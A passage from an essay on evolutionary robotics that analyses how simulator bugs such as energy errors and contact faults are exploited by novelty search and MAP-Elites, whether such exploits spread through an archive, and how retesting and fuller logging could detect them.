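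Checking energy every tenth of a second is stricter. The motors can add at most 20 joules in that time, so either throw would fail the check. But a collision fault could still add 20 joules at a time while the motors did nothing, which is enough for a hop of about 40 centimetres. A robot that used the fault twice a second could cover about 12 metres in 15 seconds, farther than the best legitimate walker's 10 metres. To catch this, the program would have to compare each gain with the work the motors actually did.

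Even that comparison needs some tolerance, because Euler's method adds a little energy to slow movements too. If the limit were zero, harmless robots would fail.

Limiting how far bodies may overlap raises the same difficulty. A foot that comes down at 1 metre per second can sink up to a centimetre into the floor in a 10-millisecond time step. A 5-millimetre limit would therefore reject many ordinary walkers and might leave the search with too few robots to work with. A 2-centimetre limit would accept the walkers, but also some robots that use the floor as a spring. Shorter time steps would make it easier to separate these robots from the walkers, but would slow the simulation.

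The check also shouldn't rely on the faulty code. If the collision code misses a robot inside a wall, it may report an overlap of zero, and the robot would pass a test based on that number. A separate program that compares the robot's path with the map of the maze would catch the error. Energy checks can similarly catch errors in reported forces. In Feldt's braking simulation, comparing the energy the aircraft lost with the work done by the recorded force would have revealed when that force was too small to have stopped the aircraft.

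Grasping research already uses physical checks, such as the overlap test that Huber and colleagues added in 2024. *DexEvolve* (2026) repairs impossible grasps instead of discarding them, so like FINS, it makes use of failed candidates. These checks test whether a grasp is possible, not how well a limit on energy or overlap would work as a minimal criterion for novelty search. Testing that would require running the same search with and without the limit.

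If a physical limit did serve as the criterion, the two-population method FINS would reward failed robots for breaking it by less. With an overlap limit of 5 millimetres, it would tend to produce robots that overlap the floor by just under 5 millimetres, some of which might still depend on the fault. FI2NS, the other two-population method, would reward failed robots for breaking the limit in new ways. That would waste effort if the designer only wanted a walking robot, but the archive of failed robots would be a useful list of bugs for someone repairing the simulator.

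A person can also act as the test. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* describes a method in which a user looks at a small set of behaviours on a screen, selects the promising ones and can then run a short novelty search from them. In Lehman and Stanley's closed mazes, this method found solutions three to four times faster than novelty search alone. A user would notice a robot flying across the room but could easily miss a foot 5 millimetres too deep in the floor. People also tire quickly, and a typical session of interactive evolution lasts only 10 to 20 generations.

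### Does a bounded space still favour sensitive bugs?

In an unlimited behaviour space, novelty search favours parents whose offspring land far away, because there is always empty space for them to occupy. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* tests whether the search still favours them after it has reached the boundaries of a limited one.

Doncieux and colleagues define evolvability by how much of the outcome space a parent's mutated copies can reach and how evenly the copies spread over that part. In the maze and the ball-pushing task, they divided the space into 2,500 cells and made 5,000 mutated copies of each individual, solely for these measurements. Under novelty search, both measures rose and then stayed high for the rest of the 1,000 generations, long after the search had reached the boundaries. Both were higher than under fitness-based or random selection.

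Limiting the space therefore doesn't stop novelty search from favouring genomes whose offspring behave very differently from their parents. The effect on bugs depends on whether those differences fall within the limit. Suppose a small change in foot angle changes the length of a throw from 100 to 120 metres. With a cap of 10 metres, parent and offspring have the same descriptor, so the bug's sensitivity isn't rewarded. But if the same change moves a robot 8 metres instead of 3, their descriptors still differ, and novelty search still favours the robot as a parent.

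The effect of a cap also depends on how novelty is measured. Doncieux and colleagues' alternative rule, which rewards distance beyond the region already explored, sent the population to the borders of the outcome space. There, the rule favoured individuals whose offspring stayed on the border, and evolvability fell. With a cap at 10 metres, such a rule could keep a population of thrown robots at that mark indefinitely, whereas under ordinary novelty search the population would move away once the mark became crowded.

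The incentive may return if the archive discards old entries, but in a small behaviour space this need not do much harm. Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries in the closed maze, and once the archive was full, each new entry replaced the oldest. Novelty search still solved the maze in all 40 runs, taking about 38,000 evaluations on average, which was not significantly more than with an unlimited archive. The maze had no known bugs, so the result doesn't show how often a search with a limited archive would return to an exploit.

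Doncieux and colleagues suggest that MAP-Elites may preserve the fragile solutions that novelty search tends to lose, because it keeps each individual until a fitter one arrives in the same cell. Under the same rule, a fragile exploit could keep its cell and continue to be used as a parent even if nearly all its offspring failed, provided its behaviour fell within the grid's range and passed any test the designer had set.

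## Do exploits stay in a few niches or take over the archive?

An exploit that keeps its cell for a whole run does little harm if it never spreads to others. Quality-diversity search seems well suited to containing exploits, because candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. Whether it contains them depends on how many kinds of behaviour the bug works for.

### A bug confined to 20 cells

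Suppose a MAP-Elites archive of two-legged robots has 1,000 filled cells. The descriptor is the fraction of time each foot touches the ground, and fitness is speed. A contact bug lets a robot vibrate across the floor, much as Cheney's soft robots did. The bug only works if both feet touch the ground almost all the time, so robots that use it fit into 20 cells in one corner of the archive.

MAP-Elites chooses parents from all occupied cells with equal probability. The vibrating robots fill 20 of the 1,000 occupied cells, so they supply 2 per cent of the parents, or 20,000 over a million simulations. If half of their offspring lose the bug, only about 1 per cent of the simulated robots inherit it. However fast the vibrating robots go, they can't displace a robot that lifts its feet, because it occupies a different cell.

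A confined exploit supplies a larger share of the parents early in a run. If the bug already fills its 20 cells when the archive has only 100 filled cells, it supplies 20 per cent of the parents. That share falls as the archive grows. Cully and Demiris list this dilution as a weakness of choosing parents uniformly, because each good solution is also chosen less often, but it helps the designer when the solutions being diluted are exploits.

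A search that rewards only speed has no such protection. Suppose it has a population of 200 and chooses each parent by picking two robots at random and taking the faster. If one robot exploits a bug that makes it faster than all the others, and its offspring all inherit the bug, the share of robots using it roughly doubles each generation at first, on average. After about ten generations, or 2,000 simulations, that share exceeds 99 per cent.

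In *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search*, Templier, Grillotti and colleagues (2024) compare MAP-Elites with an evolution strategy that optimises only fitness. On a simulated two-legged walker, MAP-Elites distributed its simulations evenly across the behaviour space. The evolution strategy ran a very large number of simulations in a few cells and never reached the most distant behaviours. It also found a better walker. The experiment involved no known bug, but if the best cells had depended on one, the evolution strategy would have used most of its simulations to exploit it.

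### A bug that works with any gait

Now suppose the bug is an integration error, like the one Sims's swimmers exploited, and that twitching a small body part adds 0.5 metres per second to any gait. In every cell, a robot that walks normally will lose to one that walks the same way and twitches, so local competition helps the bug spread. The finished archive could contain 1,000 different gaits that all rely on the same bug, and its map would show full coverage and high speeds.

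A simple model gives an idea of how quickly this could happen. Suppose every child of a twitching robot also twitches, lands in a random cell and beats any robot there that doesn't twitch. If n of the 1,000 cells already contain twitching robots, each simulation adds on average

(n / 1,000) × (1 − n / 1,000)

more. With one such cell, the bug gains about one cell per thousand simulations; with 500, it gains one every four. It would spread from one cell to 999 in about 14,000 simulations. If only one child in ten inherited the bug and won its cell, that would take about 140,000. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, say that MAP-Elites typically needs a few million simulations to build a set of robot behaviours, so there would be plenty of time for a takeover.

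Real offspring don't land in random cells, though. In a pattern-recognition task, Mouret and Clune found that most stored solutions had parents nearby on the map, and none of those they sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. A bug would therefore have to spread in smaller steps, which would slow it down. But when they traced the full ancestry of four solutions, the lineages often took long paths through many regions, and a bug could spread the same way.

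The table applies the three ways of counting exploits to both bugs. The share of parents stands in for search effort, and the last row assumes that the bug beats every legitimate gait.

| Search | Distinct bugs | Share of archive or population | Share of parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites, vibrating bug | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| MAP-Elites, twitching bug | 1 | near 100% | near 100% |
| Speed only, either bug | 1 | near 100% | near 100% |

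All three searches find the same number of distinct bugs. But for an engineer who wants to use the archive on a real robot, the bugs do almost no harm in the first search and make the archive from the second useless.

Many bugs would fall between these extremes. Suppose twitching moves any robot at 0.5 metres per second, instead of adding that much to its speed. Twitching robots can then fill only the cells where the best legitimate robot is slower. If there are 300 such cells, twitching robots can fill at most 30 per cent of the archive, and they will lose some of those cells as the legitimate robots improve.

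### Do the best solutions share one recipe?

Exploits can take over the archive only if one genetic trait can raise fitness in many cells. Vassiliades and Mouret provide some evidence that such traits exist. They call the occupant of each cell an *elite*, and suggest that elites that behave very differently may still have similar genomes. For example, all fast walking controllers might need the same high-frequency oscillator, whatever gait they produce.

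Vassiliades and Mouret measured the average genetic similarity of the elites in three tasks: a mathematical function with 100 variables, a 12-joint arm reaching for points, and a six-legged robot with 36 controller parameters. Similarity kept rising during the search in the first two tasks. In the six-legged robot, it did not change significantly between 250,000 and 500,000 simulations, but each elite's closest genetic neighbour got closer, so the researchers think these elites had split into several clusters.

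The six-legged robot is the most similar to the walking examples above, since its fitness was distance covered and its descriptor was foot-contact time. If its elites formed clusters, an exploit that depended on the genes shared within one cluster might take over that cluster without spreading to the others. But genetic similarity doesn't show that elites share an exploit, because a trait that helps a robot balance would spread in the same way.

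Vassiliades and Mouret also used this similarity to speed up the search. Their mutation method shifts a parent's genome along the line between it and another randomly chosen elite, so children are more likely to have whatever the elites have in common. If the elites exploit the same bug, this would help spread the exploit too.

Lineages in robot evolution also cross between niches. Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020), in *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, evolved robots built from jointed and rigid modules. The grid's axes were the number of jointed modules and the number of rigid modules, and fitness was the distance a robot travelled in 20 seconds. They ran three algorithms 30 times each, with 100,000 simulations per run, and traced the ancestors of every robot in the final populations. A MAP-Elites robot's ancestors covered more of the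 grid than those of a robot evolved for distance alone, although the latter had far more ancestors. An exploit that appeared in one type of body would therefore have many opportunities to reach others by inheritance.

### Giving some parents more offspring

The 2 per cent figure assumes that MAP-Elites chooses parents uniformly, but many versions don't. Suppose an algorithm chooses them in proportion to fitness, and the bug makes the robots in its 20 cells appear ten times as fast as the average legitimate robot. Their share of parents becomes

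(20 × 10) / (20 × 10 + 980 × 1) = 17 per cent

The bug still holds only 20 cells, but it now uses more than eight times as much of the search.

Other versions favour parents whose offspring have recently succeeded. Cully and Demiris give each elite a *curiosity score*, which rises by 1 when one of its offspring enters the archive and falls by 0.5 when one fails to. An elite's score therefore rises, on average, if more than a third of its offspring get in. The offspring of a newly found exploit could easily exceed that rate if it opens up a region of empty cells. If 80 per cent of them enter the archive, the exploit gains an average of 0.7 points per child, and after 20 children its score is 14. Once the region is full and only 5 per cent get in, it loses an average of 0.425 points per child. It would then take about 33 more children to bring the score back to zero, so the exploit would still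 be favoured for a while after most of its offspring had stopped entering the archive.

Designers still have good reasons to use such rules. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues report that algorithms with the curiosity score consistently did better than many others, although uniform choice was also very effective. *Monte Carlo Elites* (2021) treats the choice of parent as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the algorithm balances choosing parents whose offspring have survived against choosing those it has seldom tried. Across three test problems, every version that favoured new or rarely chosen elites did better than uniform choice on all the paper's measures. A new exploit would benefit from that preference too, but only until the algorithm had chosen it a few times.

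Templier and colleagues propose going further with JEDi, a method that learns which behaviours tend to go with high fitness and then starts evolution strategies that target the most promising ones. If a bug inflated the fitness of a few cells, the learned model would probably also predict high fitness for similar behaviours, and so direct more of the search there. JEDi is meant to find a single best solution, which makes it more like the speed-only search in the table.

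### How an exploit dies out

An exploit stops spreading if its offspring lose the precise conditions it needs, but in MAP-Elites it still keeps its own cell. Nordmoen and colleagues measured how long solutions had been in the population. Those in the speed-driven search were very young on average, because it replaced nearly the whole population every generation, while those in MAP-Elites were older. MAP-Elites therefore only has to find a fragile exploit once, whereas in the speed-driven search the exploit has to be inherited or rediscovered repeatedly unless it is among the few top performers carried over.

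A robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second by vibrating will lose its cell to one that shuffles at 0.6, but legitimate robots can't displace one that a bug records as moving at 10 metres per second. If an exploit produces a descriptor that correct physics forbids, only another exploit can take its cell, however low the first one's fitness is.

Pure novelty search doesn't reserve permanent places among its parents, so an exploit drops out once it becomes crowded. The search may return to it later, as it returned to old areas in Salehi and colleagues' spiral.

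A designer can also clear out most of the archive. Cully and Demiris describe a MAP-Elites experiment that erased all but 10 solutions every 100,000 generations. In some set-ups, this increased the number of filled cells by 20 per cent and the average quality by 50 per cent. If the survivors are a random sample, an exploit that fills 20 of 1,000 cells has about an 82 per cent chance of being wiped out each time, although the search may find it again. If it fills half the cells, the chance is about one in a thousand. Mass extinction is therefore unlikely to remove an exploit that has taken over the archive, and the confined exploits it usually does remove do little harm anyway.

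### Does testing elites again remove exploits?

Standard MAP-Elites never retests an elite, so a misleading score can stay in the archive. In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the best one-legged hopping robot in a MAP-Elites archive had a recorded score of 2,648.31, but when the researchers replayed it, it hopped forward a few steps and fell over. They suspect that it entered the archive because of a single lucky test.

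*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls an archive with misplaced solutions *illusory*. To get a *corrected archive*, researchers test every stored solution many times and place it in a new grid according to its average descriptor. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) did this with 50 new tests per solution in four walking tasks, where the robot's joints started in slightly different positions each time. Correction lowered the total score of every algorithm's archive, and MAP-Elites had the second-largest drop in three of the tasks.

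In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) retested each solution 512 times and ran each algorithm ten times per setting. On a two-legged walker, MAP-Elites did worse after correction than a version that filled its grid with random controllers and never improved them. They also discuss how MAP-Elites tends to keep solutions whose descriptors vary from test to test, because these can easily enter several cells. This bias would help some exploits, such as a bug that throws a robot in a different direction from each starting position.

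*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) introduced Extract-ME, which retests elites while the search is still running. Of every 128 simulations, it uses 96 for new candidates and 32 for existing elites. It removes those elites from the archive, retests them, and makes them compete for a place again based on all their results so far. Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, so another can move up if the top one loses its place. With 1,000 cells, if the method retested only the top elites, it would reach each one about once every 31 generations, but in practice it does so somewhat less often. Extract-ME matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard benchmarks.

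These methods correct for luck, but most simulator exploits don't depend on it. The walking tasks in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* ran in PyBullet, the same deterministic simulator that produced Huber's grasps. Testing an exploit there repeatedly from the same position would reproduce the bug every time.

Varying the starting position, like the noisy repeats of those grasps, exposes only bugs that are sensitive to the change. Even when a bug is sensitive, the result depends on how the algorithm combines the tests. Suppose a bug gives a robot a speed of 5 metres per second from 30 per cent of starting positions, and from the rest the robot falls over and scores 0. Its average speed is 1.5 metres per second, so it still beats a legitimate robot that always walks at 1 metre per second, but it would lose if they were compared by median speed, because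 its median is 0. Flageat and Cully used the median for their final assessment, but the search methods they tested mostly relied on averages.

### Can an exploit lead to a valid behaviour?

Strict tests can also remove solutions that the search needs. Flageat and Cully compared several methods, including one that tests each candidate repeatedly before it can enter the archive. On the six-legged robot and a four-legged one, this method produced smaller archives than the others. They argue that early robots can't yet walk reliably but are still important steps towards ones that can. They recommend admitting a wide variety of solutions first and testing them again later.

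An exploit might be a useful step in the same way. A robot might use a contact bug to stay upright while its legs swing in a regular rhythm. If a mutation then widens its stance enough to balance without the bug, the child inherits a rhythm that would have been hard to develop in a robot that kept falling over. This is more likely to work in MAP-Elites than in a search for speed alone, which would tend to discard the child because it is probably slower than its parent. MAP-Elites keeps the child if its different foot contacts place it in an empty cell or one with a slower occupant.

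A takeover would close off this route. If the bug improves every gait, a child that has lost it will be slower than the occupant of almost any cell it lands in. How broadly the bug helps therefore determines both how much of the archive the exploit takes and whether its legitimate descendants survive. The exploit may also produce no useful descendants, since a controller adapted to vibrating across the floor may contain nothing that helps a robot walk.

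After repairing a bug, a designer has to decide whether to continue from the old archive or start again. Nordmoen and colleagues did something comparable when they moved their evolved robots from flat ground to two harder terrains and continued each search for another 50,000 simulations. The MAP-Elites population did best on both, and the other two algorithms did about as well when they started from that population instead of their own. A repaired simulator is also a new environment, so a varied archive might be a good starting point there too. That seems likely for the archive with 20 vibrating robots, because the other 980 elites would still work. In an archive of twitching robots, every elite would slow down, and the value of continuing would depend on how well the gaits worked without the twitch.

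### What would a log need to record?

None of these studies tracked which solutions relied on a simulator bug, so the existing figures on age, ancestry and repeated tests describe all solutions together. There appear to be no measurements of how long exploits survive in an archive or how often they have legitimate descendants.

An ordinary MAP-Elites run could supply the missing data if the program kept a fuller log. For each candidate, the log would need:

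- its genome, parents and starting conditions, so that anyone could replay the test
- its descriptor, fitness and cell
- whether it entered an empty cell, replaced another candidate or was rejected
- when it lost its place, and to which candidate

The experimenter would also have to label the exploits. This could be done with the same two replays used to compare novelty search with fitness-based search, one with a known bug switched off and one with a harmless change. For an unknown bug, a replay with a much shorter time step would reveal many integration and contact errors. Labelling only the candidates that entered the archive would limit the extra computing. If a million simulations produced 50,000 entries, replaying each one twice would add 10 per cent to the computing time.

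With these labels, the experimenter could plot the share of cells and of parents that relied on each bug, and see whether each share levelled off at a few per cent or climbed towards 100. The parent records would distinguish exploits that spread by inheritance from those the search rediscovered. The replacement records would show how many exploits lost their cells to legitimate candidates and how many only to better exploits.

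Ancestry alone couldn't show that an exploit was a necessary step. A good walker might have a vibrating ancestor even though the search could easily have reached it by another route. To test that, the experimenter would rerun the search many times with the bug repaired from the start, then compare how many legitimate elites the runs with and without the bug produced from the same number of simulations.
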